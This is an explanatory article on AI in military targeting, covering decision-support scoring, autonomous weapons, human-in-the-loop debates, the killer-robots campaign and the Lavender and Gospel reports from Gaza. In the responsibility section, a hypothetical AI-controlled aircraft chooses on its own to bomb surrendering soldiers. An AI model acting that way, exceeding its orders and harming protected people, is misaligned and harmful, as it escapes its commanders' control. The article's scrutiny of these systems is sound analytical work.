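# Concern that AI is sidelining human decisions in war

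## How AI takes part in a decision to strike

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to search sensor data for possible targets, rank them and propose ways to attack them. With most of these systems, a person still approves the strike. Journalists, lawyers, officers and legislators worry that people increasingly just sign off on the software's choice of whom to kill. The worry grew with reports about Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, and again in 2026, when the United States used its Maven targeting system in the war with Iran. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep such decisions under human control (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

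Whether AI is sidelining human decisions depends on what the software does and where a person could still change the outcome. Militaries use the term "targeting cycle" for the steps from gathering data, through identifying and approving a target, to the strike and its assessment. Each force has its own version. The US Department of Defense's joint targeting doctrine, *JP 3-60* (2018), divides a fast-moving attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun condense several doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying and listing targets, executing the mission, and assessing the result. They add that in practice the phases overlap and sometimes run backwards.

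### One target, from first image to last

An invented case makes the steps easier to follow. Much of the technology in it comes from *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story that Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, produced with the AI Now Institute. The strike in that story is also fictional, but Airwars says advanced militaries already use the technology in it.

Two neighbouring countries are at war. Most evenings, a man named Anton drives a van to a disused brickworks on the edge of a border town. He may be carrying rocket parts or flour, and somebody ought to find out which before anyone attacks him.

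The cycle starts with sensor data. Imagery analysts used to compare this week's photographs with last month's, looking for changes in places an officer had chosen. Software now scans satellite images continually and flags whatever departs from the usual pattern. In the Airwars story, it flags twelve sites in a month, including the brickworks, which no officer had chosen. Such algorithms may struggle to tell a threat from ordinary variation, and at the brickworks they have detected only traffic that was not there in spring.

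Surveillance was once done by people, such as a drone crew watching the road or a linguist listening on headphones. Now a geofence, a virtual boundary on the map, logs every phone that crosses it, and software intercepts and translates the messages. Anton texts his cousin that the load is going off tonight. In his dialect, the same verb can mean sending a parcel or firing a rocket. The software translates it as "launching", which triggers an alert. The analyst on shift can see the original message but can't read it, and the human translator is unavailable. Airwars uses nearly the same mishap in its own story.

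Analysts used to work out who someone was by building a file over days or weeks from informants' reports, call records and arguments with colleagues. The software in the Airwars story matches the phone to a name through telecoms registrations, then scores the person from 1 to 10 for the likelihood of belonging to the enemy force. The score draws on social media posts, the share of the person's contacts who are enemy soldiers, phone calls, and camera sightings near bases. The system classifies anyone who scores seven or more as a member. Anton scores seven because his cousin is a soldier and the road to the brickworks passes a barracks. The case counts as urgent, so the analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, and he confirms the classification after reading about half of it.

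The next step is selection, which means deciding which targets to attack first and with what. Staff officers used to do this in meetings, with maps and weapons tables. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes how software can do much of this work. The system presents a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians, and then pairs available aircraft with suitable munitions. In the memo's example, the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for new options and gets one with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate of civilian harm. An officer, the commander and a military lawyer then weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added risk to civilians.

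The commander's approval consists of that weighing, which includes, among other things, a judgement of proportionality. The law of war forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain. Commanders have at times held this power very tightly. David Deptula, who led air operations in Afghanistan, recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that early in the war nobody on the American side could drop a bomb without the consent of the four-star general at the head of Central Command. Decision-support software leaves the approval to the commander, but it supplies nearly everything on her screen when she decides: Anton's name, his seven, and an estimate of two civilian dead. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that heavy reliance on computed figures can push out the contextual judgement on which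 a lawful proportionality assessment depends.

Machines have been taking over work in the strike itself for eighty years. Kahn (2025) traces this history in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, starting with the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, which calculated release points for the bombardier. Laser guidance followed in Vietnam, and then the satellite-guided bombs of the late 1990s, which only required the operator to enter coordinates. With the automatic target recognition now in development, the operator defines a set of targets and an area. Over the brickworks, a drone's software labels the objects beside the van as crates and uses the size and gait of the two people loading it to label them as men of military age.

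After a strike, somebody has to establish what it did. Analysts used to compare images from before and after and, where they could, collect reports from the ground. Blanchard and Bruun list damage assessments and after-action reports among the tasks that software can now support. If that software takes its labels from the targeting file, it will record one enemy fighter dead even if the van was carrying flour, and nobody will learn of the error.

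Airwars wrote its story to show the process going wrong. It chose the three minutes, the absent translator and the cut-off at seven for the story, and these details are not measurements of any real army. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, who also criticize these systems, describe similar software used by people with the time and staff to weigh its advice. The two accounts differ much more in time and staffing than in the algorithms.

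### Advice, attack and the loop

Most of the software in Anton's case consists of decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend targets or actions that a person may accept or reject. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Blanchard and Bruun place autonomous weapons only in the execution phase. They find decision-support systems in use, or close to it, at every stage from the target list to the damage assessment, while AI help with the overall goals is still more aspiration than practice. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks the civilian, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to an attack only if a person believes it and acts on it.

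A weapon can be autonomous without any AI, and some classifications of autonomous weapons include landmines. A weapon can also be autonomous even if people gave it detailed instructions beforehand. *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) compares several official definitions, which are based on selecting and engaging targets without human intervention. Governments discuss such weapons under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). According to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a weapon is not excluded from the definition just because a human operator set the parameters of its targets. The group's chair said in a September 2026 session, transcribed by the United Nations, that the definition can still apply if people fix a class of targets and the system determines which objects within it to attack.

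Another set of terms describes the person's position. A human in the loop must approve each attack, a human on the loop can only watch an attack and stop it, and a human out of the loop has no part in it. The same weapon can be used with a person in different positions. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has selected, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages the target on its own. A crew that can still break off an auto-fire engagement is on the loop. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements can determine which kind of system a weapon is.

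Terms such as "in the loop" describe a person's role in the decision but not how much that person knows. This is why there are calls for meaningful human control, which requires the responsible person to understand the system, be able to intervene in time and be able to answer for the result. In November 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) repeated its call for binding rules to preserve such control over autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The ICRC's *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain* gives a reason for human control that applies to all military AI: humans remain legally responsible for decisions to use force, and machines cannot be.

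A reviewer can misjudge by relying on a machine's output too much or too little. Relying on it more than its accuracy warrants is called automation bias. People show this bias when they follow wrong advice, according to Kahn even against contradictory evidence, or when they miss something because the machine did not flag it.

Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is right or better than the alternative. For example, a commander who trusts her instincts over a correct warning that a family lives behind the brickworks can endanger civilians.

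### Four ways to lose the decision

Put a captain in charge of Anton's case and give her full legal authority. She can be present throughout and still not decide it.

A weapon may attack without the operator approving the specific target. Suppose she sends a drone to circle a brickworks with orders to attack any van that people load there after dark, and she watches the video feed. Anton's van fits that description, so the drone dives at it. The operator made a real decision when she chose the place, the hours and the type of vehicle, and she can be held accountable for it, but she made no decision about Anton. If she had a button to stop the attack, she had only a few seconds to find a reason to press it.

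The system may also request approval too quickly or too often. At three minutes a file, a reviewer gets through 20 files an hour and 160 in an eight-hour shift. Anton's file is number 97. The captain looks at the name, the score and the estimate, and approves, as she did for the 96 before him. This is rubber-stamping, approving recommendations without a real check, and it is the central accusation in the Lavender reports. Blanchard and Bruun also warn that speed allows more attacks to follow one another before better information about the targets can arrive or anyone discovers that civilians are there.

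Suppose instead that she has all evening and reads every page. She would find the pages in order, because the file doesn't show why Anton became a target. A contractor set the cut-off at seven, when it might have been eight, and the people who drove past barracks in the training data were mostly soldiers. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that decision-support systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Blanchard and Bruun note that developers may have to settle general target types while they are still designing the system, long before a strike. They also point out that these systems are meant to simplify the battlefield by filtering out complexity and noise. The flour merchant's invoices may be filtered out as noise. Outdated records do similar damage, a problem that drew wide attention in 2026 because of the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

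In the last version, the captain has time, the underlying data are sound, and a translator tells her that the message might only mean that a delivery is leaving. The score is still seven. The system has processed months of Anton's calls and movements and she has one ambiguous text, so she lets the score outweigh her doubt. Blanchard and Bruun describe a decision-support system with a passive approver as, in effect, an autonomous weapon.

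These cases need different remedies. More time to decide helps the hurried captain but does not address the cut-off at seven. Training people not to defer to AI does not help when a drone strikes without human approval.

Kahn argues that letting a machine do the judging is not always a loss. On American aircraft carriers, the F/A-18 flight manual tells pilots to try to stay out of the loop during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle more safely than even an elite pilot can. The pilot remains responsible with both hands off the stick. Kahn also argues that a "human-in-the-loop" gives a false sense of security, and that insisting on one can add to the load on people already under stress. The example works for tasks like launching a jet, where everybody knows within seconds whether the computer was right, but nobody has a comparable test for Anton's score, and the strike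 may destroy the evidence that it was wrong.

Most rules address weapons that can strike without a person's approval. In November 2026 the CCW states gave their expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an international instrument, but according to Jurist the mandate covers only lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, not software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets. Scholars have also given such decision-support systems comparatively little attention, as Dorsey and Bo (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*. Yet most AI targeting systems in use are decision-support systems, and they raise the problems of haste, choices hidden in the data, and deference to the software.

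The UN expert group's final report of September 2026 affirms that, for autonomous weapons, compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But even for these weapons, the text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, the properties that would let a captain question a system's score. Those references were removed after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

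An older rule might apply to the software that produces the score. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. The ICRC argues that this covers decision-support systems when they influence how forces use their weapons. Blanchard and Bruun report that states have yet to address the question systematically.

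## Weapons that attack without human approval

Critics of AI in war first worried about machines that would choose whom to kill, which became known as "killer robots". A captain who sends a drone to a brickworks still chooses where and when it can attack and what type of vehicle it can target. The early critics expected weapons to take over more and more of those choices.

### How the name caught on

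Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, became interested in military robots while writing about the ethics of robot pets such as Sony's Aibo, when he noticed how much robotics research the military paid for, as he recalled in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010). The US Army was then planning a "robot army" for 2012. The Air Force was working on LOCAAS, a small flying munition meant to search 33 square miles for targets such as missile launchers and armoured vehicles, and to select one of three warhead settings. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked who should stand trial if a more intelligent weapon of this kind committed a war crime.

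In the late 2000s Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, warned that armies were about to hand decisions about killing people to machines "not bright enough to be called stupid". In 2009 he helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of scientists and philosophers. Another founder, Peter Asaro, later became a spokesperson for the campaign against these weapons and discussed them in Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020).

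Established disarmament groups at first turned the committee away. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who has studied the campaign, explains in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014) that the hype around such weapons put these groups off because they expected people to dismiss the subject as science fiction.

On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*. They asked governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone had built them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots followed in April 2013. That November, 117 states agreed to hold a meeting of experts on the subject, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. By May 2020, the campaign had 160 member organisations in 66 countries, according to *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020).

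In May 2025 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, described machines with the power to take lives without human control as "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant", and asked for a treaty by 2026 (full text in the United Nations' *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System ‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned’*). In Geneva in July 2026 he said, "Let us call them what they are: killer robots" (OODA Loop, *‘Killer Robots’ Must Be Banned, U.N. Secretary-General Says*). Overton (2026) points out in *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* that in late November there were still no binding rules after 13 years of talks.

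### Why journalists took it up

Reporters hardly needed the campaign to link military robots with science fiction. Carpenter found that the press was already using *Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* to explain them in 2007, six years before the campaign began. *Ban 'killer robots,' rights group urges* (Smith, 2012), a news story published the same day as *Losing Humanity*, opened with "Hollywood-style robots". When diplomats first met on the subject in May 2014, the Wall Street Journal referred to Judgment Day at the UN and ran a still from *RoboCop*.

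News desks also used film stills because they had few other images to show. Landmine campaigners could show people who had lost limbs, but Rosert and Sauer note that autonomous weapons had produced no such photographs and no characteristic wound, and that from the outside one may look just like a remotely operated weapon. The campaigners against autonomous weapons chose their name partly because they expected critics to mock them with science fiction whatever they called themselves. In meetings with governments, they focused on law and spoke of "fully autonomous weapons" and proportionality.

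Opponents accused the campaigners of scaremongering, but the evidence favours the campaigners. In an American survey in 2013, neither mentioning films such as *The Terminator* beforehand nor calling the weapons "killer robots" made a significant difference to people's views of them. Carpenter concludes that the name affected media coverage of the campaign but not how many people opposed the weapons.

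In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) counted how often the American press used the killer-robots frame. Among 7.9 million articles from 325 news sources between 2012 and 2020, they found 125,567 that mentioned AI, and searched those for phrases typical of each frame. The killer-robots frame appeared 480 times, about a quarter of them in the New York Times, while the frame of AI as a race between countries or companies appeared 1,702 times. As a share of AI coverage, the killer-robots frame peaked in 2015, a busy year for the campaign, when it was almost as common as the race frame. By 2020 it appeared in only 0.2 per cent of articles about AI. These articles named Elon Musk more often than any other person, and AI companies about seven times as often as campaign groups and other NGOs.

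The phrase list includes "slaughterbots" but also "human control" and "laws of war", so a sober legal article counts the same as one about the Terminator. An article on autonomous weapons that never mentions AI doesn't count. The period also ends before the Lavender reports and most of the drone war in Ukraine, so the 0.2 per cent figure can't be taken as a description of the press today.

### What the weapons can do now

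Some weapons have long chosen their own targets. In an interview for Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow gave the example of the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles an area until somebody switches on an air-defence radar, then dives into the radar. An American anti-ship missile flies towards a group of enemy ships and picks the most valuable one, or the next most valuable if an earlier missile has destroyed the first.

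Neither weapon searches for people. Writers often cite the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone with four rotors and an explosive charge, as an example of one that does. Libyan armed forces used it in March 2020 against fighters loyal to General Khalifa Haftar. A UN report said the forces had programmed these drones to attack without a data link to an operator, and The Signal's *Terminators* (2025) calls the attack the first known case of killer robots sent to hunt human beings.

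A Russian drone strike in Ukraine revived the debate in 2026. The drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July and killed three people. Ukraine recorded them as the first civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which draws on New York Times reporting. Ruberry notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) that the drone ran on a small Nvidia computer, which the company doesn't sell in Russia but resellers can supply.

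Sparrow, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, doubts that the Zaporizhzhia drone was fully autonomous. As he understands it, people decided that the drone should attack gas tanks and launched it towards a particular station, and the software only had to recognise the tanks and steer the drone into them. The drone would probably still count as autonomous under the broader reading given by the chair of the UN expert group. But it is very different from the machine in Sparrow's 2007 paper, and not all the arguments against autonomous weapons apply to both.

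### Who answers for the deaths

Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Its sensors worked and its orders were clear. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges.

His argument starts from the premise that fighting a just war requires someone who can be held morally and legally responsible for the people it kills. He writes that killing without such responsibility treats the enemy like vermin. He then considers who the responsible person could be.

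One could blame the programmers. But they may have warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong target, and a system that learns from experience can do things they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares them to parents, whom we don't blame for what their grown children do.

Armies usually hold the commander responsible because she ordered the mission. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely hard to predict. An artillery officer knows that shells can land off target and answers for them when they do. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the commander would be punished for a choice she did not make. This becomes less fair the better the machine is at choosing for itself.

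The last candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that we can blame only what we can punish, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move us to pity. No machine that anyone was building in 2007 came close to being able to suffer in this way. He concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible for the bombing, so it would be wrong to use the weapon at all. This problem is known as the "responsibility gap", a term from a 2004 paper by Matthias.

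He compares these weapons to child soldiers. A commander who sends a ten-year-old out with a rifle doesn't fully control what the child does, and the child is too young to blame.

Philosophers have challenged nearly every step of Sparrow's argument. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the claim that a machine cannot be punished. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must answer for every act in war, but they think a person of high enough standing could volunteer to sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. The courts and the bereaved would then have someone to hold responsible. That person's consent would also make the punishment fairer, though she would still be punished for something she could not control.

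The simplest reply is that commanders remain accountable because they decide to launch the weapon. An officer who launches a weapon whose actions nobody can predict has acted recklessly and can be held responsible for it. This covers many of the cases in which nobody seems responsible, but not those in which an officer carefully launches a well-tested weapon that then does something monstrous. Sparrow concedes that war has always produced some deaths for which nobody is to blame. He objects to weapons that would make such deaths normal, so the strength of his objection depends a good deal on how often they would happen, which is unknown.

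The drone in Zaporizhzhia leaves no such gap in responsibility. Whoever chose to send explosives at the gas tanks of a petrol station can be held responsible for the three deaths, if that person is ever identified. Sparrow's argument was about machines with something like beliefs and aims, and he said in 2007 that existing weapons raised no such problem. In the 2026 interview, he put an anti-tank mine at one end of the range and the Terminator, or an AI model like Anthropic's Claude picking targets, at the other.

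Human Rights Watch makes a more practical argument that applies even if machines don't have minds. If it is hard to hold anybody accountable for harm, the law is less able to deter future offences. *Military AI Governance* (Liu, 2024) lists the manufacturer, the programmer, the commander and the operator as people who might be responsible, so each could blame the others.

### Dignity

Some critics would object to weapons that attack without human approval even if the weapons never made a mistake and a general took responsibility for everything they did. They argue that delegating a life-and-death decision to a machine reduces the person it kills to an object, which violates human dignity. Rosert and Sauer trace this argument partly to Asaro.

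The argument's moral premise is that anyone deciding to kill must at least recognise the worth of the human being they would kill, even an enemy. Its factual premise is that a machine cannot do this, because it compares sensor readings with a target profile and does not understand what death is. If both are true, the victim dies without anyone having considered him as a person. Sharkey made a version of this argument in his remark about stupid machines, when he objected to giving them decisions on human deaths at all. Guterres's word "repugnant" also fits this argument better than a complaint about error rates.

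Sparrow argues in *Robots and Respect* that autonomous weapons fail to express respect for enemy combatants, or even express disrespect. A response in the same journal, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the weapons armies already accept are no different in this regard. The reply is strong, because a gunner who fires at map coordinates 20 kilometres away has never seen the men he is firing at or considered them individually.

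A defender of the dignity argument can say that the gunner, or the officer who gave him the coordinates, at least decided to kill the people at that place on that day and could have decided otherwise. That reply works for artillery but not for mines, which kill whoever comes along. Sparrow accepts that the argument counts against anti-personnel mines, and wrote in 2007 that part of what is wrong with them is that nobody takes responsibility for who dies. In 2026 he said that it is hard to get too worried about anti-tank mines. The argument therefore seems strongest against weapons that target people, and weak against weapons like the Harpy, which dives into radars.

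The objection to reducing people to data is also hard to limit to weapons, because software that recommends targets does this too. The software scored Anton seven out of ten before any officer heard his name. Mines Action Canada, a member of the campaign, argues that such software makes it easier to kill people, and easier to kill the wrong ones. If that is right, an officer's approval doesn't undo the harm of reducing a person to a score.

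Some people would accept less respect in return for a lower risk of being attacked by mistake. A farmer beside a front line might well choose a machine that hits the wrong house once a year over a respectful human crew that does so twice. Whether such a machine exists depends on how reliable these weapons are.

### The machine and the frightened soldier

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to judge proportionality, and campaigners' main legal argument is that machines would do both badly. If machines can do neither, armies cannot lawfully let them attack on their own. Sharkey told reporters in 2008 that he could see no way for autonomous robots to distinguish fighters from civilians. Laurent Gisel of the Red Cross adds that circumstances change after launch. In UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls*, he says that a fighter may surrender or be wounded,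 civilians may enter the area, or the weapon may meet a situation that nobody anticipated.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do. He argues that soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and exhaustion, whereas a robot has no life of its own to protect and can wait for more certainty before firing. At the 2014 UN meeting he accused the campaign of relying on "pathos" and "hype". Semafor's *UN Secretary-General seeks ban on AI weapons*, which covered Guterres's renewed call for a ban in July 2026, also included a roboticist's version of the claim that machines could do better than soldiers.

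Arkin is right to make the comparison with real soldiers, who commit atrocities, but the machine he compares them with is hypothetical. A fault in a recognition program would also be present in every drone that carries it, whereas a soldier who panics at a checkpoint makes one terrible mistake. Feelings can restrain people too. Human Rights Watch argues that human qualities act as a check on killing that is partly independent of the law. The comparison should therefore include soldiers who can't bring themselves to shoot as well as those who shoot too soon.

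Rosert and Sauer want binding rules on autonomous weapons, but they advise the campaign against them not to base its case on the weapons' inability to distinguish civilians from soldiers reliably. The campaign borrowed that argument from the successful campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. A landmine will never be able to tell a child from a soldier, but software improves, and autonomous weapons might eventually comply with the law as well as remotely operated ones, or better. Even opponents of autonomous weapons admit that some uses are already lawful. Rosert and Sauer would base the case on human dignity instead, and would replace the demand for a ban with a duty to keep weapons under human control.

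The Zaporizhzhia strike gives them some support. If Sparrow's account is correct, the drone did roughly what its makers intended. Better software would have found the gas tanks more reliably without making the people at the petrol station any safer.

### The person who still signs

The obvious remedy is to require a person to approve every attack. In 2007, Sparrow thought this would work for a while, but expected it to become harder to sustain as combat became too fast for human reactions and the enemy attacked the radio link between the weapon and its operator. Such attacks on the link have since happened in Ukraine. Once a person has designated a target, some drones there can keep following it after jamming cuts the connection.

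Sparrow also saw a problem that human approval would not solve. Engineers were developing cockpit software that would turn radar data into moving icons, mark each as friend or foe, and estimate the threat. A pilot who fires at an icon has made the final decision, but everything he knows about the target comes from the software. Sparrow asked whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the icon was wrong.

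That question got much less attention than killer robots. Liu argues that the image of killer robots, once useful for getting diplomats to negotiate, is "now distorting and narrowing the debate" about military AI. She notes that observers even described Lavender as an autonomous weapon, though it only helps to identify targets. *Red Herring, Meaningful Human Control and the Autonomous Weapons Systems Debate*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, similarly argues that the focus on autonomous weapons obscures the same dilemmas about control and accountability in systems that armies already use. Critics in The Conversation's *AI has already been weaponised* were saying in 2018 that existing systems made it harder for the people who press the trigger to question a proposed target. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) recommends judging each kind of system separately instead of arguing about military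 AI as a whole.

Campaigners deny that they missed the problem. Mines Action Canada says campaigners had warned since the beginning of the UN talks about systems that would give a person only seconds to confirm a target. World Politics Review's *The Real ‘Killer Robots’ Are Already Here* says the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots responded immediately when the Lavender reports appeared in 2024. If the frame had shrunk to one AI article in 500 by 2020, it also did not crowd other stories out of the American press.

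The critics have a better case about diplomacy. The campaign asked for a line between weapons that need a person's approval and weapons that do not, and software that only recommends targets falls on the permitted side. Opinio Juris' *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* (2024) explains that decision-support systems are not a formal topic in the UN talks on autonomous weapons because, in theory, a human makes the decision.

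## Gaza and approvals that take seconds

An Israeli intelligence officer who checked targets for strikes in Gaza said he spent about 20 seconds on each one. He was one of six officers who described software named Lavender to +972 Magazine and its sister publication, Local Call. The Israeli military denies much of what they said. Their account has still become the standard example of people approving strikes without really making the decision, though some parts of it are better supported than others.

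### The Gospel and Lavender

The war began after militants led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240 on 7 October 2023. That November, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* drew on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence to describe a system called Habsora, or the Gospel. The Gospel recommends places to bomb, including the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that it draws on intercepted messages, satellite footage and social networks. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", the military's list of targets ready for attack.

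A former officer told +972 Magazine that a person checks each target before an attack but needn't spend much time on it. A source from the unit that produces the targets said the number its staff could generate was what counted there. Each target's file gave the number of civilians a strike would probably kill. When the general order was "Collateral Damage 5", officers could attack any target with five or fewer expected civilian deaths.

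Lavender marks people instead of buildings. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), the military trained it on information about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for people who resembled them, and scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score, as could frequently changing phones or addresses. Anyone above a cut-off became a potential target. Officers moved the cut-off up and down, and at its peak the system marked about 37,000 people.

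In earlier wars, the military had bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer had to cross-check the evidence about the man's rank and find out where he lived and when he was there. After 7 October, the military decided to allow such bombings for every member of Hamas's military wing, and the list of targets grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands. Officers at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it was right in 90 per cent of cases. From then on, the sources said, nobody had to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the software had picked someone.

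They did have to check that the target was a man. The army assumed that neither group had women in its military wing, so a woman on the list meant the software had probably made a mistake. Dozens of times a day, the officer the magazine calls B. spent about 20 seconds on this check, long enough to hear whether a voice was male. He said he had "zero added value as a human". The strike then needed only a check on expected civilian deaths. Other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the marked men and alerted an officer when one entered his family's home. Three sources said the military used only unguided bombs on the junior men, to save the expensive ones.

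### What the figures imply

Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, so one officer working eight-hour shifts could approve the whole list in 26 days. The Washington Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre early in the war. If they had all done nothing else, they would have finished in 41 minutes. Spending an hour on each person would have taken them between 15 and 16 shifts. The soldiers had other work, and information about where a man sleeps goes out of date, so no real office would have matched these figures exactly. But the length of the list alone doesn't explain a 20-second check, which is a ninth of the time that even the hurried analyst in Anton's case had.

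At an error rate of 10 per cent, 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on the list. But if the sample contained 300 people, chance alone means the true number could be anywhere between about 2,400 and 5,000. The test also applied to only one cut-off score. B. said that on days with too few targets, officers attacked people with lower scores, who were less certain matches. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reported that target officers apparently accepted a probability of 80 per cent. If, as it appears, this is the probability that a person was a correct target, 200 of every 1,000 people with that score would be the wrong people.

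The definition of a militant was loose as well. A source who worked with Lavender's data scientists told +972 Magazine that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If the staff who checked the sample used the same definition, they would have counted a rescue worker marked as a militant as correct. At its longest, the list had more names than the roughly 30,000 members Israel estimated Hamas had in Gaza, although it also covered Islamic Jihad.

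Listening for a male voice would catch few of these errors, because the person wrongly marked was usually male too. B. said that most of the errors happened when a Hamas member gave his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man, and the software marked whoever now carried it.

Neither the 37,000 nor the 3,700 is a count of deaths or approvals. The sources also disagree about the timing. The army gave sweeping permission to rely on Lavender about two weeks into the war, but an officer called E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two, then stopped mainly to save bombs. If E. is right, much of that bombing came before the army dropped its checks. Another source remembered that everyone Lavender had marked went into the tracking software a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza.

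### What the military denies

In a reply to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military could attack. It denied using any AI that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of military advantage and civilian harm. John Kirby, a White House spokesman, said the United States had not verified the magazine's report, according to Dawn's *US looking at report that Israel used AI to identify bombing targets*.

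The denial about prediction is hard to believe, because the officer who led the AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had described such a system in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. +972 Magazine obtained footage in which he explains that the system finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and that his unit ranks the results and sets a threshold. He also stressed that humans make the decisions. Three people familiar with Lavender later described its scores to The Washington Post. Lavender may well be a database, but it contains predictions about who is a militant.

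The IDF's description of its directives could be accurate even if everything B. said is true, since directives don't show what people did in practice. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible, since both describe software that processes the data first but they differ on how much vetting follows. A legal article in *JUSTICE* credits the IDF with procedural safeguards that promote critical use of the system.

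The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, and its findings partly support both accounts. Vetting a target took between three minutes and five hours, far from 20 seconds in every case. But at the start of the war, the military reduced the number of pieces of intelligence from human sources needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. A soldier said that poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any confirmation. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male. He thought it acceptable to halve the work in war, but objected that they sometimes skipped it entirely.

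The 20-second approvals therefore probably happened in some units some of the time, not across the whole army throughout the war. Both investigations relied heavily on anonymous sources, and outsiders can't tell whether some of the same people spoke to both.

Senior commanders were in a poor position to correct a hasty approval because their intelligence reports did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm. One former senior official doubted that the people who prepared the reports always knew.

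### Who set the numbers

B.'s superiors set the rules for these strikes, though his 20-second approvals make him easy to blame. They had decided that a man's rank no longer mattered, that the army could bomb him at home, and how many civilians could die with him. Two sources told +972 Magazine that the limit for a junior militant was 15 or 20 civilians in the first weeks, though B. said it fell to five for a time and then rose again. Commanders also kept demanding more targets, and B. said they "really shouted at us."

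If B. had spent an hour on each file and caught every mistake, he would have removed 3,700 names at the reported error rate. That would have left 33,300 men whom the army could bomb at home, along with up to 15 or 20 civilians for each man. A better check would have spared many people, but the policy that endangered most of the others would have stayed in place.

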